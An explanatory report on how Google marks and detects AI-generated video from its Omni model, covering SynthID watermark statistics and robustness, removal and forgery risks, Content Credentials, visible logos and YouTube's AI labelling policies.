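Google has not disclosed whether video frames go through the same encoder as still images, whether every frame carries the same payload, or how the decoder combines evidence from different frames. It has also published no error rates for video.

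Other researchers have been more open about these choices. *Pixel Seal* (2025) adapts an image watermark to video and treats the computation needed to run an encoder on every frame as a serious obstacle. Marking only occasional frames takes less computation, but compression can then damage the watermark more easily, and the decoder has to search through many unmarked frames. *Pixel Seal* instead averages part of the encoder's calculation across neighbouring frames, since they look alike. In its tests, this was much faster than marking each frame separately, without reducing quality or durability. DeepMind says that every frame carries a watermark, which would be compatible with a similar shortcut, but its published descriptions don't show that it uses one.

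### Why a clip needs its own threshold

How the decoder combines frames matters a great deal for false positives. Take the 240 frames of a ten-second Omni clip. Suppose the decoder wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked frames, that errors in different frames are independent, and that a single flagged frame is enough to flag the clip. An unmarked clip then escapes only if all 240 frames do, so the chance of a false alarm is:

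$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{240} \approx 0.21$$

Even though the decoder is correct on about 99.9% of unmarked frames, about 21% of unmarked clips would get a false flag. For 40-second clips, the figure would be about 62%. The rule used here is only an illustration, as Google has not published its own.

An operator could fix this by making the test for each frame stricter. To bring the false positive rate for ten-second clips back down to 0.1%, the decoder could wrongly flag no more than about one unmarked frame in 240,000. But a stricter test would also miss more watermarked frames, especially in compressed copies. The operator could instead require the decoder to flag at least four of the 240 frames. On the same assumptions, this would wrongly flag only about 0.01% of unmarked clips.

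The assumption of independence is unrealistic, however, because consecutive frames look nearly the same. If something in a shot causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. In the extreme case of a video showing one frozen picture, all 240 frames would give the same result. The false alarm rate would then be 0.1% under either rule, so requiring four hits would not lower it. Real clips lie somewhere between independence and this extreme, and it is hard to calculate where.

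The safer solution is to give the whole clip one score and set the threshold using whole unmarked clips. The p-value method above would work with clips in place of pictures. Combining frames could also help the decoder recognise damaged copies, because weak evidence from many frames can add up even when no single frame is convincing.

But averaging the whole file into a single score would dilute the signal from a ten-second Omni shot inserted into a 90-second news report. Checking the report in segments avoids this and shows viewers where to look, which may be why Google reports results that way. It also brings back the problem of repeated tests, on a smaller scale. Checking picture and sound separately in nine ten-second segments creates 18 chances for a false alarm. At 0.1% each, and again assuming independence, about 1.8% of unmarked files would get at least one.

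## How well the watermark survives editing and attack

Most damage to a watermark is accidental. When people forward the flood clip, their apps shrink and compress the file, and someone may crop it or add a caption. A much smaller group wants to remove the watermark or add one to content that shouldn't have it. Google DeepMind has published detailed results for ordinary edits to still images, but no comparable figures for video or for deliberate attacks.

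### Ordinary edits to still images

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, so their results come from a related image model, not Omni. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection in computer vision research, because they consider photorealistic content the most likely source of misinformation. They watermarked each photograph, altered the marked copies in 30 ways, and checked whether the decoder still found the watermark. People can easily make these changes with a phone or a social media app, or software makes them automatically.

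In one round, Gowal and colleagues varied the strength of each change at random within a range that kept the picture usable and its meaning intact. In the other, they used the most severe setting, usually the end of that range. They ran the same test on seven versions of five rival systems. They set a single threshold for each system so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average across the severe changes. The table shows the share of watermarked images the decoders detected.

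| Type of change | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, most severe | Best rival, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, such as hue or saturation | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.8% (StegaStamp) |
| Noise, such as random grain | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100.00% (StegaStamp, WAM) |
| Overlays, such as text or emoji | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% (InvisMark, StegaStamp, WAM) |
| Quality, such as compression or blur | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100.00% (StegaStamp) |
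| Spatial, such as cropping or rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% (WAM) |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% (WAM) |
| All 30 changes | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% (WAM) |

On colour, noise, overlays and quality, at least one rival did about as well as SynthID-O or slightly better. SynthID-O's advantage was in surviving spatial changes and combinations of changes. StegaStamp found every watermark under severe noise but only about 15% after severe spatial changes. WAM, an open system from Meta, came second overall but missed the watermark in about one image in six at the severe settings.

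The comparison probably makes SynthID look better than it is. DeepMind chose the 30 changes and also trained SynthID to withstand a wide range of common edits, so the training probably included changes much like those in the test. Gowal and colleagues note that developers often overlook simple changes such as flips and small rotations. A rival system trained without flipped pictures will do badly on flips. That is a real weakness, but it doesn't show which system would better withstand a change that none of the developers had planned for.

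Performance can also fall below the "most severe" results, because the strongest version of an edit isn't always the hardest for the decoder. Gowal and colleagues point out that a neural network can have more trouble with a small rotation than with a quarter turn.

### Where the image watermark is weakest

Combined changes matter most for the flood clip, because a copy that has passed through several group chats has usually undergone more than one change. After combined changes at random strengths, SynthID-O missed about 4 in 10,000 images. At the severe settings, it missed about 194 in 10,000, which is still a low rate but far higher than for any single type of change.

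Editing damages the payload more than the basic signal. After severe combined changes, the decoder read 89.46% of the payload bits correctly, or got about 14 of the 136 bits wrong in a typical image. Gowal and colleagues ran this test without error correction, so a deployed system could recover more. SynthID's separate detection score helps most in these images. Detection fell from 98.06% to about 92% when the researchers counted matching payload bits instead.

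Image size also affects detection. The results in the table are for images of 512 by 512 pixels. Gowal and colleagues repeated the test at ImageNet's original sizes, which average 469 by 387 pixels, and report that SynthID-O detected more than 97% of images across the severe changes. The miss rate could therefore be up to ten times as high as in the main test, although SynthID-O again beat every rival by a wide margin. Messaging apps often shrink what people send, so viewers are more likely than researchers to have small copies.

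### What happens to video

Google DeepMind says on its older product page that the watermark in videos remains detectable after cropping, filters, changes to colour or frame rate, and lossy compression. The page gives no detection rates for any of these.

Compression is probably the biggest worry. A codec, the software that compresses and decompresses video, saves space partly by discarding detail that viewers won't miss, and an invisible watermark consists of that kind of detail. *COVER* (2026), which proposes a video watermark to address this problem, describes codec compression as the one step that almost every real video goes through, and as a remaining gap in watermarking research. The flood clip is compressed when Google saves it, probably again when a platform processes the upload, and perhaps a third time when someone forwards it. *COVER* doesn't test SynthID, so it doesn't show how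 well Google's system survives compression.

Having many frames may offset some of this damage. If compression destroyed the signal in nine out of ten frames, a ten-second Omni clip would still have 24 readable frames. But compression may well damage neighbouring frames in much the same way.

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how often SynthID survives in video after ordinary edits or upload to social platforms. This is the largest gap in the evidence on Omni's watermark, and it wouldn't be expensive to fill. A research group could upload a few hundred Omni clips and as many camera recordings to several platforms, download them again, and run both sets through the detector. Google could run this test more easily, since it owns Omni, the decoder and YouTube.

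Some recent studies are relevant but did not measure how well SynthID survives editing or attack. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a March 2026 test by the publication Indicator, in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. That test assessed the platforms' labels, not SynthID, which OpenAI adopted only in May. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) included SynthID-marked images in an experiment on whether chatbots can recognise fake faces. They cite earlier research as finding that even basic edits can degrade SynthID's signal. This is compatible with DeepMind's results, because a weakened signal can still be strong enough to detect.

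The other evidence from real use comes from individual cases. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a widely shared fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared it on several platforms, The Next Web reported in *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Full Fact has also found a SynthID watermark in a fake video.

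These cases show that the watermark can survive outside the laboratory, but not how often it does. If compression had removed the watermark from the McConnell image, Snopes would have found no watermark to report. Reported failures can also mislead, because the Gemini chatbot sometimes gives the wrong answer about a file whose watermark is intact, as Lead Stories found in *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026).

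Meta's experience is a good reason to want an independent test of SynthID, because outsiders could correct Meta's account of its own watermark only by running their own test. Meta says that its watermark, a different system called Content Seal, is meant to survive common edits. In July, a Reuters analysis found that Meta's detection tool failed to recognise some of the company's own AI images after cropping, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. SynthID may well do better than Content Seal in practice, and SynthID-O handled cropping almost perfectly in DeepMind's own benchmark.

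### Screen photos, small edits and simple pictures

EBU Spotlight also reports that SynthID itself failed to detect a watermark in a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. This is one observation about a still image, and the article doesn't describe the camera, the angle or the picture, but photographing a screen is a plausible way to defeat the detector. The camera tilts the picture, shifts its colours, picks up glare and the screen's pixel grid, and then compresses the result. These changes resemble the combined changes on which SynthID-O performed worst, with some extra damage that Gowal and colleagues don't describe testing.

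People often film screens, for example to show a friend something on television, so a viewer who receives the flood clip filmed this way may get a negative result even though nobody tried to hide anything. Screen-recording software is likely to damage the watermark less, because it copies the picture directly and mainly rescales and compresses it.

Google's advice for the Gemini app, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, points to further limits. It asks people who check a screenshot to crop tightly around the image and not to upload a collage. It says the app sometimes can't give a clear answer because a very simple or abstract picture may not have enough detail to hold a watermark, and a small edit may not carry a detectable one. Google also says that the watermark usually survives rescaling, recolouring and compression, but may be lost "after many alterations".

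The warning about small edits is the most troubling for Omni, because a tiny change to real footage, such as new words on a protester's banner, can reverse its meaning. Google says every Omni video carries a watermark, but this doesn't guarantee the decoder can find it. Detection depends largely on whether Omni marks the whole frame after such an edit or only the part it changed, and Google has not said which it does. Gowal and colleagues list handling "fractional watermarks" among the problems that still need work.

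Very simple pictures, such as plain title cards and flat cartoons, have less detail in which to hide a signal. This seems less worrying because, although such pictures can mislead people, realistic footage of streets and faces usually has plenty of detail.

### Removal, forgery and copying

Deliberate attacks are a harder problem because an attacker can look for weaknesses the developers missed. Gowal and colleagues want to prevent people from removing or forging watermarks, and from copying SynthID or extracting its secrets. Copying matters mainly because it makes the other attacks easier. An attacker with a working copy of the encoder could watermark any content, and one with a copy of the decoder could test attacks in private.

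Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind write that perfect security is impossible, and that training a system to withstand the worst possible changes remains largely unsolved. Stronger protection also tends to make a watermark more visible or worsen its performance in other ways. They therefore aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive for outsiders who can submit files but can't see inside the system. They prepared for attackers with more knowledge than they expect real ones to have, and used red teams to find weaknesses, but they don't report how often any attack succeeded.

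This is a sensible goal for a company that marks billions of files, because meeting it could stop a spammer from cheaply removing the watermark from thousands of videos. It offers less protection against someone who cares about a single video. For example, a person who wants to release a fake confession by a candidate the night before an election needs only one copy without a watermark, and might put a great deal of effort into making it.

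People online already say that they can remove SynthID watermarks, according to EBU Spotlight.

Updating the decoder can't repair the watermarks in files that people have already downloaded, so a weakness in an old encoder may persist in every file it marked. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the detector also recognises media from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Apple is due to join them. A flaw in the shared technology could therefore affect several companies at once.

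Forging a watermark gets less attention than removing one, but it could do more damage to trust in the system. Suppose a resident films a real flood that the local authority wants to deny. If someone could add a false SynthID watermark to a copy of the footage, anyone who checked that copy would be wrongly told that AI had made or edited it. The resident would then have to prove that AI wasn't used, and many people would stop listening before she could.

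Forging a watermark does more harm than removing one, because it makes positive results less reliable, and those are the results people have most reason to believe. Removal only adds another negative result, which is uninformative anyway. The politicians' images that Full Fact investigated show how a forgery might feel for the people involved, although nothing suggests that anyone forged a watermark in that case.

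DeepMind ties each watermark to its picture to make forgery harder, but the resident's best defence would probably be evidence that doesn't depend on SynthID, such as her original file, a signed record from her phone, or other people's videos of the same flood.

### Who should be able to use the decoder

On 7 October 2026, Google gave everyone access to the SynthID Detector website, as Romero reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (2026). A local reporter, for example, can now check a suspicious video for the watermark without asking Google for special access.

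An attacker can use the detector's website to check whether an attempt to defeat the watermark has worked. Without a decoder, they would have to guess. Google DeepMind warns on the site that someone who tries many transformations may find one that escapes detection, as the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es reported in November.

The more detail a watermark check gives, the more it can help both journalists and attackers. Both can use details such as which part of a video carries a watermark, or whether the result is uncertain.

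Google can reduce the risk by limiting how often people use the tool. In the Gemini app, it allows about ten image checks and ten video checks in any 24 hours. This slows trial and error, though a patient attacker could spread the work over days or use several accounts. The limit could also be a nuisance for a small newsroom during an election or a disaster. Gowal and colleagues also mention limiting how quickly people can query a detector.

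Attackers who have the decoder itself can do more than those who can only submit files to it. Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy in that case, because attackers can study the model and test it without limits. Google currently keeps control of the image and video decoder. This protects the watermark, but outsiders can't inspect how the decoder reaches its answers and have to trust Google to run it properly.

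iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that a public detector gives malicious people a certificate of authenticity. Someone could post a fake together with a screenshot showing that Google's tool had found no watermark. They wouldn't even need to defeat SynthID, because a video from a generator that doesn't use it would give the same result. This is a serious risk, but it comes from people misunderstanding a negative result, and clearer wording could reduce it. Closing the website would take a useful check away from honest users, while Gemini would still offer a negative result to anyone who wanted one.

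Public access also lets outsiders find mistakes, as Full Fact did within two weeks of the website's opening. Fact-checkers see images that a company's test collection may not contain, and they have a reason to publish the failures, though Google might eventually have found the problem itself.

Gowal and colleagues hope that cryptographic signatures will eventually ease the conflict over access. Only the holder of a secret key can create a digital signature, but anyone can use it to check that a message is genuine. The public could verify a watermark that worked this way without being able to forge it. Signing wouldn't prevent removal, however, and Gowal and colleagues expect such a watermark to need a larger payload, so the signature could be among the first things compression destroys.

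## Signed metadata and visible marks on Omni videos

Content Credentials already use the kind of digital signature that DeepMind hopes to build into watermarks. They are stored in the file's metadata, separate from the picture, so they have room for both the signature and a detailed history of the file. However, software can delete that history without changing any pixels.

### How Content Credentials work

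Suppose the flood clip starts on a Pixel phone whose camera app adds credentials to video. When the user stops filming, the app creates a record:

1. It lists what happened, for example that a camera captured the video at a certain time.
2. It calculates a hash of the video data and adds it to the record. A hash is a short string of characters, and changing even one bit of the video gives a completely different one.
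3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches for the matching public key.

Checking software uses the public key to test the signature, and the test fails if someone has altered the record. The software also hashes the video again and compares the result with the hash in the record. The two hashes must match exactly, whereas a watermark decoder has to tolerate damage. Ordinary recompression therefore breaks the match, as does editing a flood into the scene.

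A valid signature alone doesn't show that a record is true, because anyone can create a key and sign a false record with it. The software therefore also checks the certificate against a trust list of recognised authorities. *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* (Richardson, 2024) gives the example of a record that names a particular camera model, where the trust list helps a platform confirm that detail.

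If another tool that supports the standard edits the video, it adds its own entry, with a new hash and signature, and can keep the phone's entry as part of the history. Checking software can still test the phone's signature but not the phone's hash, because the file no longer contains the original footage. The viewer has to trust that the editing tool checked the original before editing it.

A valid record also doesn't show that a video's content is true. Google Cloud says C2PA counts even an AI-generated image as "authentic" if valid credentials describe how it was made, and the standard doesn't guarantee that the statements in a record are accurate.

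### From the phone to the group chat

Here is what could happen to the flood clip's record on its way to a viewer, if the phone signed the original.

| Step | What the record shows | Result of a check |
|---|---|---|
| A Pixel films the dry square | A camera captured the video | Valid |
| Omni adds the water and the user downloads the clip | Google's AI tool made or edited the video, and possibly the phone's entry too | Valid, signed by Google LLC |
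| Someone trims the clip in software that ignores credentials but leaves them in the file | The same entries, with a hash that no longer matches | Invalid |
| A platform strips the metadata | Nothing | No credentials |
| A viewer saves that copy and forwards it | Nothing | No credentials |

The second row is the least certain. According to Google Cloud, Google automatically signs every video that a supported model creates or modifies, and the record lists "Google Media Processing Services" as the app or device. Google Cloud doesn't specify whether Omni keeps an earlier entry from a phone. Without that entry, a viewer would learn that Google's AI had handled the clip but might not be able to tell that the square was real.

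A more precise description of the edit could help. According to the teaching site rgb.ir, the record of a fully AI-generated image includes the code "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", from a vocabulary that the news standards body IPTC maintains. It also has a code for composites with AI-made elements, which would suit the flood clip better. Google Cloud's guide doesn't specify which code Omni uses for edited footage.

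An "invalid" result doesn't necessarily mean that a video is fake. Google Cloud treats any change by a tool that doesn't support C2PA as tampering, so a news editor who trims a clip in old software can get the same result as a forger. Google says the Gemini app may also report credentials as invalid because of software bugs or an unsupported version of the standard.

Platforms may remove credentials unintentionally. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard, gives the example of a platform whose software doesn't support it yet. But someone who wants to hide the use of AI can get the same result with a screen recording, which requires no technical skill. Forging a record with Google's signature would be much harder, because the forger would need Google's secret key or a way to make Google's systems sign something false.

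Google made these records easier for other companies to read in August 2026, when it released Credentio, a free software library that checks credentials without sending the file to Google. *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026) reports that the same code runs in nearly 40 Google products, which have handled tens of billions of files. The library only checks records for now, so a platform that recompresses videos would need other software to write a new entry, and would still have to choose to keep the history.

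### Which Omni videos carry credentials

DeepMind lists the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube as products whose Omni videos carry credentials, but it lists no API. For developers, whether the videos carry credentials depends on which of two Google services they use.

There is good evidence that Omni Flash videos made on Google Cloud's business platform carry signed metadata. When Google released the model there on 30 June, Gerstenhaber (2026) wrote in *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market* that both marks were on by default. Google Cloud also lists the preview version of Omni Flash among the models whose output it signs automatically. The phrase "by default" leaves open whether some customers can switch the credentials off.

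The evidence is weaker for the Gemini API, Google's other service for developers. In its guide to Omni 1.1, Google promises SynthID on all videos but doesn't mention credentials. This doesn't prove that they are missing, because Google often names only SynthID. Artlist says all outputs carry both marks, but it doesn't specify which Google service it uses. A developer could test a given version in minutes by generating a clip and opening it in a C2PA checker.

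Google Vids is in a similar position. Google announced that every clip made there carries SynthID, and again didn't mention credentials in that context.

Even if Google signs every file, customers may not receive the signed metadata. A company that resells Omni might add captions or recompress the clip before delivering it, and could easily lose the metadata, though the SynthID watermark would probably survive.

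### Using a watermark to find a lost record

A watermark can survive when a platform strips the metadata, and a signed record can document an edit too small to carry a detectable watermark. The tool's operator can also link the two by storing a copy of the signed record online and putting an identifier for it in the watermark. Software that finds the watermark can then look up the record, even if the file has lost its own copy. C2PA calls this a soft binding because it still works after changes that would break the hash.

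C2PA illustrates this with a photographer, Alice, who watermarks her picture of a damaged monument. A malicious user posts a screenshot of it as fake news, and some platforms strip the credentials. Another user's browser finds the watermark and retrieves Alice's record. Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc have shown that the lookup can work across companies. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*, a single browser extension detected both companies' watermarks and fetched the matching credentials.

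Google doesn't appear to offer this for Omni. It describes SynthID and Content Credentials as two separate marks on the same video and notes that the Gemini app can't read credentials stored separately from the file. A viewer who finds SynthID in a copy of the flood clip that has been stripped of its credentials therefore has no public way to recover them.

The image version of SynthID has enough space for an identifier that could link a video to a stored record. But a lookup would require the decoder to read the payload correctly, and the payload is more fragile than the basic signal. Google would also have to store records for billions of files and decide who could see them. The record would describe the original file, so a viewer would still need to compare her copy with it to check for later changes. Still, if the record included the phone's entry, she could use it to confirm that the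 square was real, which she can't do with SynthID alone.

### Proving that footage came from a camera

Google also uses Content Credentials to show that pictures came from a camera. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain that labelling only AI content can lead people to wrongly assume that everything without a label is real, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Google instead separates media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without such proof.

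The Pixel 10 was the first Pixel whose camera app adds credentials to photos. It adds them to every JPEG, including those without AI edits. If the owner later edits one of these photos in Google Photos, Google Photos adds new credentials whether or not the edit used AI. If a photo had no credentials, Google Photos adds them only after an AI edit.

The system depends on the phone keeping its signing keys safe, so the Pixel 10 creates and stores them in a separate security chip. Before Google issues a certificate, its servers verify that the request comes from a genuine phone running a trusted camera app, and check how recently the phone received security updates. The phone also has a clock that the user can't change, so it can add a reliable timestamp without an internet connection, provided it has stayed on since it last synchronised the clock. This would help a resident who films a flood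 after the mobile network has failed.

Each key signs only one photo, because if a phone reused its key, someone could link a picture posted under the owner's name to another she had posted anonymously. But this also means the owner can't use the keys to show that two photos came from the same phone, even when she wants to.

None of these checks establishes what was in front of the lens. Someone could play the fake flood clip on a good monitor, photograph it with a Pixel 10, and get a valid record that a camera took the picture. The record would be accurate but would make the fake more credible. Photographing the screen may also destroy the SynthID watermark, and with it evidence that the clip was made with AI. Comparing the image with other people's pictures of the same street would be a better defence than any signature.

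Lynch and Hanna describe photos only. In May 2026, Google announced that video credentials would reach Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones "in the coming weeks". It also announced that Meta would start labeling camera-captured Instagram media that carries credentials, including photos and videos from Pixel phones, but gave no date.

The label could make camera credentials much more useful, because people would see it without checking the file. It would also give someone with a fake a stronger reason to film it off a screen. Meta could reduce that risk by using the label "captured with a camera" rather than "real", because the signature can support only the first claim.

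### Visible marks and the August 2026 change

Google began adding visible marks to AI videos a year before Omni. Google's *We’re bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) announced them for all videos from its earlier generator, Veo, except those made in Flow by subscribers to Ultra, the company's most expensive plan. Business Today (2025) described the mark, in the lower right corner, as "very subtle and easy to miss".

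Omni clips also had a visible mark, which The Verge's *You can now turn off Google Gemini’s visible watermarks* describes as a "sparkle" in the bottom-right corner. The sparkle is the Gemini logo, so it helps only people who recognise it and know what it means on a video.

Some users hated the visible logo. In a post on Google's developer forum titled *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, one user complained that the logo ruled out any use of the clips, "from an instagram post to a feature film". The same user didn't mind the invisible watermark and asked why it wasn't enough.

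On 14 August 2026, Google announced a setting called Media Watermark, which lets users turn off the visible mark. It covers images, videos and music from the Gemini app and Flow, and Google planned to add it to Search. Turning off the mark affects everything the user makes from then on, so someone who turns it off for one film project could easily forget and later send friends an unmarked joke video. SynthID and Content Credentials stay on either way.

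The option isn't available in countries where the law requires visible marks, according to Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who leads the Gemini app. Google says on its help page that Flow automatically marks videos from users who live in India, South Korea or Vietnam, but Thairath Online reports that Ultra subscribers in those countries can use the option. The help page is the better source for Flow, though the rules could differ in the Gemini app.

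Woodward called the change a balance "between creative control and safety", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*. User demand clearly played a part. Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026) reported that when he asked users for their biggest complaints about Gemini, removing the visible mark was among the ten most popular requests. The EU's code on marking AI content probably didn't prevent the change, since it requires at least two layers of marking, according to PPC Land, and SynthID and Content Credentials already provide two.

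There is a reasonable case for Google's decision. A small logo in the corner did not stop people determined to deceive, but it spoiled the work of honest film-makers and advertisers. It could also mislead viewers who took its absence as a sign that footage was real.

But many misleading videos don't come from people determined to deceive. Someone might make the flood clip as a joke for friends who know it's fake, and one of them might forward it to people who don't. The sparkle logo would have warned at least some of those people, because most people who forward a video don't crop it first. Making the logo optional also worsens the implied truth effect, because only some Omni videos now carry it.

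### What a casual viewer loses

Search Engine Journal called turning off the visible mark "just a visual change" because Google's tools can still identify the file. That is true for a fact-checker who already suspects the video and knows where to check it, but someone scrolling through a group chat could only have used the visible mark.

If the flood clip arrives without a logo, a neighbour who wants to check it has to suspect it first, then save the file, run it through a checking tool and understand the result. People who find a video convincing have little reason to check it. Johnson's husband believed the spaghetti clip even though he knew about the AI test. The neighbour sees brown water in a familiar square without any hint that AI might be involved, and during a real storm she may have only minutes to decide whether to move her car.

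Platforms can partly replace the logo by reading the invisible marks and showing their own label, as YouTube does with some AI videos. However, the label appears next to the video on the platform's pages, so people who are forwarded a saved copy won't see it.

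## How Omni videos are labelled and policed on YouTube Shorts

YouTube is in a better position than any other platform to label Omni clips. It includes the model in its apps, hosts the videos that users remix, and shows viewers the results, so it can label a remix without checking for a watermark. Shorts, YouTube's format for videos of up to three minutes, was getting 200 billion views a day in March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

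### How a user remixes a Short

Suppose a baker posts a Short of herself selling bread in a market square. Other users can remix it unless she changes a setting. A viewer could tap Remix, then Reimagine, and ask Omni to show the square flooded while she keeps serving. They could also pick a suggested prompt, upload up to three photos for Omni to use, or tap "Add me to this scene" to put their avatar next to her. Omni generates the clip with new sound, and the viewer can edit it further before publishing.

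The Remix feature dates from late 2023, according to Digiday's *YouTube's AI remix push exposes a looming reckoning for the creator economy*, but at first it only let people reuse existing video or sound. In March 2026, YouTube's *Reimagine* (2026) introduced a tool that used Veo to turn a single frame of a Short into a new eight-second clip. With Omni, users can rework up to ten seconds of the Short, so the model can use a person's movements as well as their appearance. Tubefilter's *YouTube's new AI tool can add your likeness to Shorts* notes that users can even replace the people in a Short with someone else.

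The photos raise the same problem as uploads in the Gemini app. YouTube advises users to name a person, object or animal in the prompt and add at least one photo, but its instructions include no step for getting consent from anyone pictured. For a different Shorts tool, which makes a photographed person dance or do karate moves, YouTube's *Create content for Shorts using AI-generated features* tells users to get permission before using photos of others. The same page says YouTube's AI tools are designed to help people avoid making photorealistic images of identifiable people. That is hard to reconcile with Omni remixing, which YouTube (2026) advertised at launch as a way to appear alongside your favourite creator.

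It's also unclear what the remixer can make the baker say. Google's restriction on speech editing should apply to remixes too, but a remix gets newly generated sound, and YouTube tells users to describe any specific audio they want without mentioning a limit on speech.

When the user publishes the flood clip, YouTube adds identifying metadata, a digital watermark and a link to the baker's original. For clips with avatars, YouTube specifies that it adds SynthID, C2PA metadata and a visible watermark to both published and downloaded copies. In August, Google introduced a setting for turning off visible marks in the Gemini app and Flow, but did not announce it for YouTube.

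The link is the most useful of these additions for this clip. A viewer who follows it can see that the baker and the square are real and that the water isn't, which she couldn't learn from the SynthID watermark. But she has to think to tap it, and a copy saved to someone's phone has no working link.

The baker might find out about the remix late, because YouTube sends creators at most one summary notification of new remixes a day and three a week. If the flood clip spreads during a storm, she might not hear about the clip until the storm is over.

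PPC Land reported that, at launch, Omni remixing accepted only English prompts and wasn't available in the EU or the UK. In June, YouTube's instructions still limited it to English but no longer listed any excluded regions. This is weak evidence that Europeans had gained access, because YouTube was still rolling the tool out to "most users". YouTube's list of countries for AI features in Shorts includes the UK but no EU members, though it mainly describes older tools based on Veo.

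YouTube has meanwhile expanded its use of Omni. Stout (2026) reported in *Made on YouTube 2026* that YouTube was adding an editor to Shorts and YouTube Create that trims pauses and reorders clips when users ask in a chat.

### What the AI label tells viewers

Since 2024, YouTube has labelled videos whose creators disclosed the use of AI. Most of these labels appeared in the expanded description, which viewers had to open. Videos about sensitive subjects, such as elections, wars, natural disasters and health, had a more prominent label on the player.

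In May 2026, YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) replaced this with a rule based on realism. When a photorealistic video has been generated or meaningfully altered with AI, the label appears as an overlay on Shorts and directly below the player on longer videos. For unrealistic, animated or slightly altered content, the notice stays in the expanded description.

The overlay is an improvement for people who would never think to check a video, such as the neighbour with the car. However, it shows only that AI made or altered the video, and she would still need the link to find out which part is false.

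Because the label is placed according to realism, a video's potential for harm also doesn't affect where the label appears. If the remixer turned the baker into a cartoon who sells mouldy bread, viewers would find the notice only in the description. That is reasonable for most cartoons, since few people mistake them for recordings, but a cartoon can still damage someone's business.

Creators who use AI elsewhere have to disclose it themselves. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires this when realistic AI content:

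- makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't,
- alters footage of a real event or place,
- shows a realistic scene that never happened, or
- includes AI-generated music as the main focus of the video.

One of YouTube's examples of content that creators must disclose is a tornado moving towards a real city, so the flood clip qualifies. Creators don't have to disclose beauty filters, colour correction, sharpening, a clone of their own voice, or obvious fantasy, such as someone riding a unicorn.

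YouTube says the label doesn't reduce a video's audience or its ability to earn money. This gives honest creators less reason to hide their use of AI, but it also means a label alone won't slow the spread of a hoax. Creators who consistently fail to disclose AI may have videos removed or lose their place in the YouTube Partner Programme, which lets them earn money from their videos.

### Automatic and permanent labels

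Since May, YouTube has also looked for undisclosed AI use. If a creator leaves the question about AI unanswered and YouTube's systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use", YouTube labels the video and notifies the creator. In most cases, a creator who disagrees can remove the label by answering "No" to the question.

9to5Google noted that YouTube had given little detail about whether anyone reviews such a change. The help page describes only the creator's answer, which suggests that no one has to approve it. If so, automatic detection mainly helps with people who forgot to disclose AI or didn't know they had to. Someone who posted a fake flood video on purpose could answer "No". YouTube can still add a label after a manual review, and the creator can't remove that label.

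YouTube also makes labels permanent on content from its own AI tools, so the remixer can't remove the one on his flood clip. YouTube knows its own tool made the video, so it doesn't have to guess.

C2PA metadata can also make a label permanent, but YouTube has described this rule in two ways. In May it applied the rule to metadata showing that a video was "fully generative AI". The later help page refers to content containing C2PA metadata, without that condition. Read literally, the help page's wording would put a permanent AI label on an unedited video from a Pixel phone, because the Pixel camera app also writes C2PA metadata.

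The narrower version is almost certainly the right one, because YouTube's explanation for viewers says that it carries over an AI disclosure when valid credentials, in version 2.1 or later of the standard, show that AI made the entire video. This rule leaves out edited footage. If someone films a real square and adds the water with AI, the record may correctly show that AI made only part of the video, which would not trigger a permanent label. YouTube also uses C2PA metadata for a separate notice, "Captured with a camera".

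### A remix compared with an upload from Flow

If the remixer instead makes his flood clip in Flow, downloads it and uploads it as an ordinary Short, YouTube has to recognise it as AI-generated from the file or rely on his disclosure. The file leaves Flow with SynthID and Content Credentials, much the same marks that the remix starts with.

| | Remix made in YouTube | Flow upload with its metadata | Flow upload that has lost its metadata |
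|---|---|---|---|
| How YouTube can learn about the AI | Its own tool made the clip | Content Credentials, the uploader or automatic detection | The uploader or automatic detection |
| AI label | Automatic | Automatic if the record shows that AI made the whole video | Only if the uploader discloses AI or YouTube detects it |
| Can the uploader remove it? | No | No, if the label comes from such a record | Usually, unless it follows a manual review |
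| Link to the original Short | Yes | No | No |
| Effect if the baker opts out of remixing | YouTube deletes the clip | None | None |

A dishonest uploader can easily create the situation in the last column by making a screen recording of the video, which removes the metadata. The SynthID watermark would probably survive, so the uploader would gain much less from this if YouTube checked for the watermark.

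YouTube has not disclosed whether it checks uploads for SynthID. It says it applies automatic labels based on the use of its own tools, C2PA metadata and detection by "internal systems", which could include a SynthID decoder, an AI classifier or both. Google owns both YouTube and the decoder, so there is no obvious technical obstacle to checking uploads. Indicator's March test of platform labels doesn't show whether YouTube does so, because it used OpenAI media from before OpenAI adopted SynthID.

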